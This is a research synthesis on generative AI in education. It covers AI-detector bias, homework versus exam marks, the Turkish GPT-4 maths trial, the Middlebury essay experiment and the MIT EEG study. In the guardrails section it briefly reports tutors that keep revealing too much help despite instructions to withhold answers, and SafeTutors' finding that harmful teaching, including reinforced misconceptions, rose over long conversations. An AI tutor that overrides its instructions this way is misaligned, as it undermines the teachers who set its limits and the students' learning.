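Detector bias makes false accusations more likely for some students than for others. In the example with 100 cheats and a 5 percent false-positive rate, suppose that 100 of the 900 honest students write in a second language and that the detector flags them at the rate Liang and colleagues found. It then flags 61 of them, along with 40 of the other 800 honest students. More than half of the flagged students are now innocent, and most of those innocent students are second-language writers.

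At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a student who writes 30 honest essays over a degree has about a 26 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A flag is also hard for a student to disprove. When a student copies from a book, the teacher can put the two passages side by side, but a detector provides no original to compare with the essay. GPTZero, which sells a detector, has said that schools should not use such tools to punish students.

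Records of how a student worked are better evidence than the finished text. At Purdue, the course's server saves successive versions of each program, and the staff do not treat a high Argus score as proof. Three staff members examined the suspicious cases separately, then met to agree on each one, and the review took each person about eight hours. Among the 150 students with the highest scores, they found too little evidence to pursue four, whose code had an innocent explanation such as earlier programming experience. The staff had no independent record of who had used an LLM, so nobody knows how many of the 267 were innocent. Scores were low in 2020 and 2022, before LLMs were widely available, which suggests that Argus rarely gives unaided work a high score.

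### Coursework marks and exam marks

Teachers who give up on catching individual cheaters still need to know whether homework marks reflect what students have learned. The usual measure is the correlation, r, between homework and exam marks. It is 1 when the two rise together in an exact straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when better homework marks tend to go with worse exam marks.

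Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, calculated correlations for three courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China over two semesters. The highest was about 0.50, others were between 0.19 and 0.29, and one was negative. Homework was a better guide in the course built on routine procedures than in the more advanced ones. Handwritten homework was no better a guide than online homework, as one would expect if students copy chatbot solutions by hand.

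These numbers are rough, because the advanced classes had only 25 to 30 students. With 28 students, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues also have no figures from before ChatGPT, so they cannot show that the correlations fell. Homework may always have predicted exam results poorly in multivariable calculus. The correlation will also be low if nearly everyone earns full marks on homework, because the marks then hardly distinguish one student from another.

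The Purdue records do go back that far, but the researchers compared exam marks with the suspicion score, not the homework mark. In 2020 the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. Perhaps the few students whose code looked unusual then were experienced programmers, who would also do well in exams. The correlation was near zero in 2022 and 2023, then fell to −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026. In 2026 the students staff had flagged averaged 61.9 percent across three supervised exams, compared with 73.5 percent for the others. Students flagged on a single assignment averaged 69.4 percent, and those flagged on eight or more averaged 54.4 percent.

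Weaker students may have been more inclined to use LLMs, so LLM use did not necessarily lower these students' exam marks. But whether it caused their weakness or only hid it, a teacher can no longer rule that weakness out from a good homework mark.

Homework and exam marks can also move in opposite directions. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. They estimate that within about six months of starting to use AI, students' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had higher homework scores but about the same exam scores. A high homework mark therefore did not show whether a student had worked through the exercises or handed them to AI.

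Grades at a large Texas university have risen in courses where AI can do the work. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed more than 500,000 of the university's marks from 2018 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* reports that the share of A grades in courses exposed to AI rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. Inflation alone does not stop grades from ranking students, since the order would stay the same if everyone's mark rose by five points.

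*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) comes closer to testing the ranking. It examines whether scores on the SAT and ACT, the American university admission tests, became worse at predicting grades in courses where AI could do more of the assessed work, and finds no detectable decline. This counts against the fear that AI has stopped grades from ranking students meaningfully. But course grades usually include supervised exams, which would keep the ranking sensible even if homework marks had become meaningless. The university also stopped requiring test scores in 2020, so the later data leave out many students.

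Larger drops in marks need careful interpretation. At Brown University, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, marks halved when a professor made students take an exam without AI. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), an analysis of one widely publicised classroom episode, considers other explanations for such drops, including test anxiety and changes of format. It cites a research synthesis that found a correlation of −0.24 between anxiety and university students' test results. Anxiety would then account for only about 6 percent of the variation in marks, so it is unlikely to halve a whole class's average. A harder or unfamiliar exam could lower marks more. Even when cheating is the most likely explanation for the class as a whole, the drop is not enough to establish which students cheated.

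### Cheating without a loss of learning, and the reverse

A student can break the rules and still learn just as much. A student who already writes good lab reports and has a chatbot write their twelfth acts dishonestly, but may miss little practice. Another student, on a course that bans AI entirely, breaks the rule by asking a chatbot why a proof works, but may learn more by doing so and then writing the proof alone.

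Students can also stop learning without breaking any rule. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a course at the University of Washington Bothell in which the lecturer removed exams and told all 46 students to use AI in all their work, though reflections had to be in their own voice. A student there could let AI write all the code and understand none of it without committing misconduct. *Integrating Generative AI into University Coursework Assessments* treats this as a problem of validity, meaning whether an assessment measures the knowledge it is supposed to.

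The distinction affects what the cheating surveys can show about learning. Copying a friend's homework skips the practice just as asking a chatbot does. If AI had merely replaced copying, with the same students skipping the same amount of work, the method of cheating would have changed but those students would be learning about as much as before. Even then, some learning might be lost, because, as Challenge Success notes, the friend who explained the chemistry homework learned from explaining it.

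### Changing the assessment

Many universities have moved assessment back under supervision. Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 in spring 2026. Supervision makes it much clearer whose work the mark reflects, and many students want that. Most of the Dartmouth students surveyed by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon thought AI cheating was making graded take-home work increasingly unfair, and many felt pressure to use AI on it to keep up. But students cannot write a long research essay in a timed exam. Scarfe and colleagues also acknowledge that exams at home are easier for students with mental health conditions or responsibilities that keep them from campus.

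A supervised exam also only measures learning. Students still have to practise beforehand, and one response is to check quickly that they understood what they practised. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course that allowed AI on homework and gave in-person written quizzes based on the assignments. The share of work students said they did with AI had no meaningful linear relationship with their quiz scores, whereas the relationship at Purdue was strongly negative. Perhaps students studied the AI's code because they knew a quiz was coming. The evidence for this is thin, because the course had no comparison group without quizzes and relied on students to report their own AI use, which Rismanchian's undergraduates often denied.

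Oral exams make it harder for students to present work they do not understand, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. Ashley Kannan, a history teacher in Illinois, told Toppo that he now builds a standard written paragraph around one-on-one conferences with his eighth-grade students, and that their writing looks different as a result. This is one teacher's impression. Ten-minute conferences with 30 students would take five hours, and a lecturer with 584 students would need more than 97 hours.

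Other teachers specify how much AI each assignment permits. The Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale, which DeJager describes, helps them set that level according to what they want to measure. One assignment might ban AI because the teacher needs to see independent writing, and another might let students brainstorm with it if they also submit their original notes. Such rules make clear what counts as a breach, but they don't show whether students comply. The school district in Laguna Beach, California, developed a Google Docs add-on in which students declare how they used AI on an assignment. Surveys suggest that students generally declare it honestly, though the surveys also rely on self-reports.

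Some teachers are giving up homework instead. Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Toppo that some assignments are useless, but that some of the tens of millions of minutes of homework schools set must be useful, so stopping it all would mean less learning. Pope suggests starting homework in class, where a teacher can see within ten minutes who has finished and who is stuck.

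## A Turkish high school gives its maths classes GPT-4

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when students can use a chatbot while practising in class. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey practised maths, some with GPT-4 and some without it, and then all took an exam without help. The researchers' earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the prompts, the exercises and the tables behind the published percentages.

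### Three versions of one lesson

The experiment took place in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's maths curriculum, including logic, probability and the equations of lines. The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers then assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The main analysis covers 839 students who had completed a background survey. It excludes the honours classes because the school does not fill those at random.

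In every session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and finally took a closed-book exam without laptops. For each exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem that used a very similar idea. In one grade 11 session, students practised finding lines parallel or perpendicular to a given line, and on the exam they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the practice problems and the exams, and both counted towards students' grades.

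The groups differed only in the practice period. The control group used textbooks and notes and had no laptops. The other two groups also had a chat window that resembled ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. Each of these two groups had a different prompt, which is the set of hidden instructions the model receives before the student types anything. The prompt for the version called GPT Base consisted of the problem and a few lines of instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the solution would usually get it.

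The other version, GPT Tutor, had a much longer prompt. Teachers supplied one or more correct solutions to each problem, with a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps leading to it. They suggested first asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and they warned that some students would take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. The researchers added general rules telling GPT Tutor to ask for the student's work before helping, start with as little information as possible and never provide the full solution. It could still tell students whether their answer was right.

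### Higher practice marks and lower exam marks

The table gives scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated difference, adjusted for students' previous grades, teacher, grader, grade level and session.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from control (95% interval) | Exam effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | | |
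| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) | −0.01 |

The trial's best-known percentages are relative to the control group's average score. On the practice problems, the control group averaged 28.4 points. Students with GPT Base scored 13.7 points higher, or 48 percent, and those with GPT Tutor scored 36.1 points higher, or 127 percent. On the exam, the control group averaged 32.1 points, and the GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower, or 17 percent. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* described the practice results as 48 and 127 percent more problems solved correctly, but the figures refer to marks awarded under a rubric.

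Seventeen percent sounds larger than 5.4 points because the exams were hard and the control group's average was low. The standard deviation in the control group was 27.7 points, so the effect size is:

−5.4 / 27.7 ≈ −0.19

Contractor and Reyes get the same figure when they compare the trial with others. A loss of 5.4 points is about as large as the gap the researchers' model predicts between two students whose averages the year before differed by four points out of 100.

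The interval is wide, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 point to nearly 10, or 3 to 30 percent of the control group's average. The estimate also depends on the analysis. The loss is 3.5 points, or 11 percent, in the simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues registered in advance, which does not adjust for previous grades. It is 6.4 points when they include the honours classes and 6.9 when they include students who skipped the survey. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss in any of these analyses, so it is much more certain that there was a loss than how large it was.

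Laptops alone probably do not explain the lower scores, even though screens can distract students. The GPT Tutor group had the same laptops and scored about the same as the control group, which had none.

The trial is also a first test of the hope that chatbots will help students who have no tutor. About 62 percent of the students had a private tutor. GPT Tutor did not improve the exam scores of the other 38 percent, with an estimated effect of −1.3 points and a margin of error of about 4 points. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap on the exam did not clearly change.

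### Copied answers or wrong answers

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores in two ways. Students might have used it as a "crutch", as the researchers put it, and skipped the thinking that practice was meant to make them do. Or they might have learned wrong methods from it.

The chat logs support the first explanation. The researchers grouped students' opening messages on each problem by type. In the first session with GPT Base, 38 percent of these messages only repeated the question and 29 percent were requests for the answer. By the fourth session, repeated questions had fallen to 26 percent and requests for the answer had risen to 36 percent. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message in the fourth session was an attempted answer, at 24 percent, and another 22 percent were requests for help working out the problem. Students averaged 15.5 minutes per session on GPT Base and about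 two minutes more on GPT Tutor.

Each class received its tool at random, so the tool itself must account for much of this difference in behaviour. But we can't tell from the logs whether asking for answers caused the lower exam scores. Not every attempted answer reflects careful work either, because GPT Tutor would confirm a correct answer, and a student could have kept guessing until one was right.

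The second explanation is plausible because GPT Base often made mistakes. The researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer 51 percent of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42 percent of replies, and it made only an arithmetic error in 8 percent.

The researchers then checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base had been wrong about the matching practice problem. Its mistakes clearly lowered practice marks. Its estimated benefit was 45 points smaller on a problem where its reasoning was always wrong than on one it always solved. On the matching exam problems, the estimated difference was only 2.9 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as reasoning errors did, although a student who followed the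 steps should have caught some of the arithmetic errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were simply copying.

Their own estimates leave more room for the effect of errors than this conclusion suggests. Arithmetic errors went with a fall of 9.9 points on the matching exam problems, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Multiplying each estimated fall by how often GPT Base made that kind of error gives a rough total for both:

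0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9 ≈ 2.0 points

That would be more than a third of the 5.4 points. The remaining loss of about 3.5 points is the estimate for problems GPT Base always solved correctly, with an interval from a loss of 8.8 to a gain of 1.8. So copying correct answers probably did some harm, but the trial is too small to establish this separately from the harm done by wrong answers.

The same calculation helps explain why GPT Tutor raised practice marks so much more than GPT Base. On problems that GPT Base always solved, it raised marks by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. GPT Tutor's lead therefore seems to come mostly from the correct solutions the teachers put in its prompt.

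### What students believed they had learned

After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The GPT Base group scored lower than the control group but did not report learning less or doing worse. The GPT Tutor group did no better than the control group but rated its exam performance higher and the practice period as more useful.

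These students could not easily have known they were mistaken, because they never saw how they would have scored after practising with a textbook, and few people would notice a difference of five points on a hard exam. User ratings, which most of the developers in Harvey and colleagues' study collected, would have made GPT Tutor look like a success.

The researchers also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the chatbot's help. Students who had used GPT Base offered about two minutes more than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered nearly four more. These offers may have been reasonable, since a chatbot in the exam would probably have raised their marks.

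### Guardrails removed the harm but added no gain

The working paper's title said that generative AI can harm learning. The published title adds "without guardrails", which fits the results better, but some summaries still leave out that qualification. In 2026 FutureEd, an American education think tank, described the trial as finding that students who used AI to study maths learned less than those who practised without it, although this was true only of students who used GPT Base.

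GPT Tutor did not improve learning either. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that removing a loss is not the same as producing a gain. The estimate for GPT Tutor is fairly precise, so a benefit of more than about two points, or 0.08 standard deviations, is unlikely. Students more than doubled their practice marks but did no better on very similar problems half an hour later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had "tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*). A better tutor might do more, and tutoring systems did produce gains in some later trials, including the one in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026).

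It is also unclear which guardrail worked. GPT Tutor withheld solutions, but it also had correct solutions to check students' work against and advice from teachers who knew where students go wrong. GPT Base had none of these. If GPT Base's mistakes caused part of the harm, supplying the right answers may have prevented that part even without the rule against revealing them. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a trial to separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of supplying them to the tutor. It would compare students who have no tutor, a tutor that withholds answers and a tutor that may explain them, and test everyone without AI two weeks after the unit.

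Determined students may still get answers from a tutor that has been instructed to withhold them. The same paper describes a tutor that kept giving too much help until its developers added a separate program to supervise its replies. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of ten models that anyone can download and run, the rate of harmful teaching rose from 17.7 to 77.8 percent as conversations went on. Harmful teaching included reinforcing misconceptions as well as revealing too much. The models were fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

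### How far the result extends

All the students attended one school, and 77 percent had two parents with college degrees, so they were probably better off than most Turkish teenagers. The study covered only maths, where a student can earn full marks by copying an answer without understanding it. A student who gets help with an essay, by contrast, may still have to decide what to argue.

The students used the chatbots for at most six hours of class time over a term, and took each exam straight after practising. The researchers did not test them again a week or a month later. By then the loss might have grown, as Bjork's work on desirable difficulties would suggest, or disappeared once students revised. The researchers also did not test students at the start of each session, so the trial gives no evidence that students lost skills they already had. The GPT Base group may well have learned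 something from practice, only less than the control group.

The grading may have encouraged copying. Practice marks counted towards the final grade, so asking GPT Base for the answer was a sensible way to earn them. Many schools grade homework the same way, so the result is relevant to them, but it may not apply where practice carries no marks.

The trial used the 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model would solve nearly all of these problems correctly, so practice marks would probably rise by more than 48 percent. The effect on the exam is harder to predict. Students would no longer learn from wrong solutions, but they would have even less reason to check what they copied. The trial's closest estimate comes from the problems that GPT Base always solved, where students lost 3.5 points on the exam, though the true effect could be zero. Applying that estimate to a current model is still an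 extrapolation, because those problems were probably also easier.

### Later experiments

Contractor and Reyes collected 24 estimates from 14 experiments in which students with and without AI took the same kind of unaided test, and GPT Base's −0.19 is the lowest. The others show that access to a chatbot does not always lower scores, but most of them involved university students, often in laboratories, so they do not show that the Turkish result was a fluke.

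The closest parallel comes from the Technical University of Munich, where Bassner and colleagues gave programming students a 90-minute exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, a tutor called Iris that guides students towards a solution, or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but their gains on a supervised test without AI were within 0.07 standard deviations of the control group's. As in the Turkish study, better practice need not mean more learning. Unlike the Turkish study, this one did not find that an open chatbot harmed learning or that a guarded one had an advantage over it.

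Attempts to help students use AI better have had mixed results. Hou and colleagues gave 95 undergraduates construction-engineering material to review. Those who used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations above those who had only lecture slides, while those who used AI without the prompts scored 0.09 above. At the University of Nottingham, Franco and colleagues gave some students of Esperanto written advice on learning with ChatGPT. The students pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not improve. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues found that economics students gained 0.34 standard deviations when they could use an AI tutor throughout a session. When students had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. "Guardrails" can mean any of these designs, so evidence that one works does not show that the others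 do.

The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, concluded in 2026 that tutors designed to withhold answers had not consistently produced better results than learning without AI. Two of the researchers behind the Turkish trial have since tried changing what students practise. In Chung, Zhang and colleagues' *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 770 high-school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same guarded chatbot. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, while a program chose problems of suitable difficulty for the rest. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam. Because every student had the chatbot, the gain comes from the choice of problems, and the trial cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped.

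## Writing essays with AI: the Middlebury and MIT experiments

Students who write an essay learn partly by reading about the topic and partly by writing about it. A chatbot can help with the reading while doing the writing for them. Two experiments on essay writing have opposite reputations. At Middlebury College in Vermont, students with access to ChatGPT scored higher on unaided tests than students without it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker patterns of brain activity and struggled to quote their own essays.

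### Learning a topic in 35 minutes

Contractor and Reyes ran the Middlebury experiment in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates, whom they recruited for "a study on learning" without mentioning AI. They randomly assigned each student one of three technical topics: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Few knew much about their topic, and the students averaged 30 percent on a five-question multiple-choice test at the start.

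The students then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received an introductory text that takes about five minutes to read. The students were randomly assigned to one of two computer labs. In one, they could use AI, and each computer had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open in a browser tab. In the other, they could search the web but not use AI, and supervisors watched for violations. All students then took a second five-question test without help. About a week later, they returned without knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten questions and wrote another essay on a different aspect of the topic, again without help.

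On the immediate test, the control group answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher. A week later, the control group averaged 50.0 percent and the AI group's lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). The later result is less certain, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 8 points. Both leads are small, at about a third of a question out of five on the first test and four tenths of a question out of ten on the second. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the lead shrank.

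Cheating may have inflated the result on the immediate test. The share of students who later admitted using unauthorised help on that test was about ten percentage points higher among those with AI access, perhaps because ChatGPT was still open in front of them. When Contractor and Reyes exclude everyone who admitted it, the effect size falls from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody admitted to cheating in the second session, and the supervisors caught no one. The delayed test is therefore the cleaner measure of learning, though its result is only borderline statistically significant.

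The essays show a similar pattern. Graders who did not know which students had used AI, together with an LLM grader, rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's. Some of that lead came from ChatGPT's own writing, since a detector classified 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text as AI-generated. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the AI group's essays were still 0.24 standard deviations better, though chance could explain this difference too. Their clearest advantage was in using evidence and examples. Essays in the AI group resembled one another no more than those in the control group, so the experiment does not support the worry that AI makes everyone's writing alike.

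These results count against a general claim that writing with a chatbot prevents learning. They provide much less evidence about the fear that students' writing will deteriorate over a term or a degree, because the students had access to AI for only one 35-minute session. Middlebury is also a selective college, and most of its students already used AI.

Students who had access to AI judged its effect fairly accurately, unlike those in the Turkish trial. On average, they thought it had raised their score on the delayed test by 3.0 points, close to the estimated effect of 3.9 points. Control students thought AI would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

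### Tutors and ghostwriters

The average gain combines students who used ChatGPT in very different ways. A research assistant used the chat logs to separate students who had it tutor them (augmentation) from those who had it write for them (automation). The table compares each group with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay, with AI | Unaided test a week later (95% interval) | Unaided essay a week later (95% interval) |
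|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 46 | +0.09 | +0.24 (−0.04 to 0.53) | +0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |
| As a ghostwriter | 7 | +1.50 | −0.24 (−1.02 to 0.53) | −0.14 (−1.03 to 0.74) |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.28 (−0.16 to 0.73) | +0.25 (−0.24 to 0.73) |

The seven students who used ChatGPT as a ghostwriter submitted by far the best essays, but they had no advantage left on a test a week later. Many teachers would expect this, and Contractor and Reyes write in their abstract that gains "fade for students who have AI write for them". With only seven students, however, the true difference from the control group on the later test could be anywhere from a full standard deviation worse to half a standard deviation better.

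These seven students also chose to have ChatGPT write for them, rather than being randomly assigned to do so. Five of them were men, compared with about a quarter of the students who used ChatGPT as a tutor. They also knew more at the start, averaging 43 percent on the first test against the tutoring group's 27 percent. Contractor and Reyes adjust for such differences and call the comparison descriptive, but they cannot adjust for every reason a student might delegate, such as boredom with the topic.

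Between the two sessions, the ghostwriting students' lead in essay quality over the control group fell by 1.64 standard deviations, a statistically significant drop. The drop is poor evidence about learning, because the detector classified 86 percent of the text in their first essays as AI-generated. Graders were comparing ChatGPT's writing with the control group's in the first session, and the students' own writing with the control group's in the second. The lead would have fallen sharply even if the students had learned a great deal.

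The sorting of students into groups is uncertain. When Contractor and Reyes had an LLM classify the same conversations, it put 18 students in the ghostwriting group instead of seven. A request to rewrite a clumsy paragraph, for example, can reasonably be counted as ghostwriting or not.

Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same tool avoid the problem of selection. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised later unaided scores. In one of the four, the Turkish trial, the guarded tutor beat the ordinary chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. Gallegos found a gain of 0.22 from written guidance. In secondary schools, Kreijkes and colleagues had students read texts with AI, and those who also had to take notes scored 0.13 to 0.14 higher afterward. The belief that explanations teach more than finished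 text therefore has better support from these experiments than from seven Middlebury students, although the other two of the six found no clear benefit from steering.

### Whether the gain would carry over to homework

Contractor and Reyes propose two reasons for the average gain. The first is that AI moved time from writing to reading. The control group spent 53 percent of its learning time on writing activities such as drafting and note-taking, and 44 percent on reading and searching. Students with AI access reported spending about five percentage points less on writing and four more on reading and searching. The second reason is enjoyment, which rose from 5.2 to about 5.8 on a ten-point scale, though the increase was not quite statistically significant.

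Access to AI probably caused both changes, but the experiment can't show that either one caused the learning. Five percentage points of a session lasting about half an hour is less than two minutes, and that little extra reading seems unlikely to account for the whole gain. The explanations students got from ChatGPT may have mattered more.

Contractor and Reyes also model how a student divides effort between research and writing. Both add to the student's knowledge, and writing also improves the essay. An AI tutor makes each minute of research more productive, which encourages the student to do more of it. An AI ghostwriter supplies an essay whose quality doesn't depend on the student's effort, so the student has less reason to do either. In this model, AI increases learning when the gain from tutoring is larger than the loss from delegating the writing, and students who care less about the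 knowledge delegate sooner.

Students in the experiment had unusually good reasons to keep learning. They earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes with each correct test answer, and more tickets for the quality of their essays. They gained little by finishing early, because they had to wait until at least 50 minutes into the one-hour session. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the topic and the essay.

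At home, a student can stop as soon as the essay exists. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Over the learning session, the control group's test scores rose by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added another 0.28. If learning increases in proportion to time, then a student with AI would match the control group's 32.6 minutes of learning after:

32.6 × 1.02 / (1.02 + 0.28) ≈ 26 minutes

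So a student who used the chatbot to finish seven minutes early would lose the whole advantage. Learning is unlikely to be exactly proportional to time. But ChatGPT can produce 500 words in well under a minute, so many students could save far more than seven minutes.

Other evidence suggests that students do use AI to spend less time on their work. In Strömberg and colleagues' study of Chinese students, the exam losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring system over ten years. Study time on the problems that AI could most easily answer fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and students later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. Contractor and Reyes themselves do not take their result to mean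 that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

### What the MIT experiment measured

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied what happens in the brain while people write. They divided 54 participants from local universities into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no tools. Over four months, everyone completed three sessions in the same group, and a smaller number returned for a fourth.

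The participants wore scalp electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the small voltage changes that large groups of nerve cells produce when they fire together. Researchers divide this signal into frequency bands, such as theta (roughly four to eight cycles per second), alpha (eight to 12) and beta (13 to 30). Kosmyna and colleagues calculated connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely the signals at two electrodes are related. Connectivity was strongest overall in the group without tools, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

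EEG measures the timing of brain activity very precisely but its location poorly. It gives little information about deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. The researchers acknowledge this limitation on the study's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website. EEG also does not measure learning. Reading and pasting text is a different task from composing sentences, so one would expect different brain activity even if people remembered equally well after either task.

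The researchers also interviewed participants after each session. ChatGPT users had more trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. They also felt the least ownership of their essays, while people who wrote without tools felt the most.

The quotation result is believable. It fits Slamecka and Graf's older finding that people remember words better when they produce them themselves, since someone who pasted a paragraph from ChatGPT never composed its sentences. But students rarely need to recite an essay. In their critique of the study, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding matters more than wording. They point out that the researchers had asked participants about their essays' arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

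The search group had weaker connectivity than the group without a tool, but its members could quote their essays just as well. They looked up information but still wrote the sentences themselves, with no visible harm to recall, which suggests that outside help may not always weaken memory.

The low ownership that participants reported may also be accurate. Stanković and colleagues note that people who had ChatGPT write part of an essay had created less of it. Low ownership matters for academic integrity because it suggests that many users know the work is not wholly theirs, but it isn't evidence that they have lost a mental ability.

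The MIT and Middlebury results can therefore both be right. Kosmyna and colleagues did not test how much participants had learned about a subject, and Contractor and Reyes did not ask students to quote from their own essays. A student who had ChatGPT write an essay on CRISPR might remember none of its sentences, but might still answer more questions about CRISPR correctly than a classmate who worked alone, if ChatGPT had also explained the subject well.

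### Problems with the brain data

With 18 people in each group, only fairly large differences are likely to be detected reliably. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers more often settle for an 80 percent chance, which by the same calculation would require about 100 participants, nearly twice as many as took part.

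The number of comparisons is a more serious problem. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant even if ChatGPT had no effect on the brain. The researchers report correcting for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the description how consistently the researchers had done so or how they had chosen the tests.

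The counts of brain connections are also easy to misread. In the study, a "significant connection" is one that was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them does not necessarily have weak brain activity. The groups' ranking varied across frequency bands. According to the critics, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands, and in the beta band it had more significant connections than the group without tools.

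Brain activity probably differed between the groups, but the data are too weak to support a detailed account of which mental processes ChatGPT suppresses.

### The session in which the groups swapped

The fourth session of the MIT study came closest to testing what people can do after they stop using ChatGPT. Eighteen participants returned. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written without tools now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement. They use the term "cognitive debt" for the idea that relying on AI has negative mental effects that appear later.

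A simpler possible explanation is that the people who gave up ChatGPT only lacked practice at writing without it. They were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the group without tools had already done so three times. The participants were also writing on prompts they had seen before, and familiarity can change both brain activity and performance. Stanković and colleagues suggest comparing them with people who write on a familiar prompt with the same tool as before, but the study had no such group.

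Even the direction of the recall result is in doubt. In the abstract, Kosmyna and colleagues report higher recall among people who switched from unaided writing to ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues found that, in the results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to unaided writing did better at quoting correctly, but the discussion section says the opposite. With so few participants, a difference in either direction might not mean much. The session also cannot show that using ChatGPT eroded people's skills, because nobody measured how well the ChatGPT users wrote unaided before the study.

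### From "cognitive debt" to brain damage

The study attracted worldwide attention within weeks. The MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* lists CNN, *The New Yorker* and *USA Today* among the outlets that covered it. Some scientists urged caution, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, but many educators were less careful. In Learning and the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap*, an education blogger complained that people who usually pride themselves on scepticism were treating the study as the final word on AI's harms because it confirmed what they already believed and included neuroscience.

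The researchers objected to much of the coverage. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether LLMs are making people dumber. They ask journalists to avoid phrases such as "brain rot", "brain damage" and "terrifying findings", and say the paper contains no such language. On the study's website, they describe the work as preliminary and list its limitations, including the small, local sample and the use of a single chatbot.

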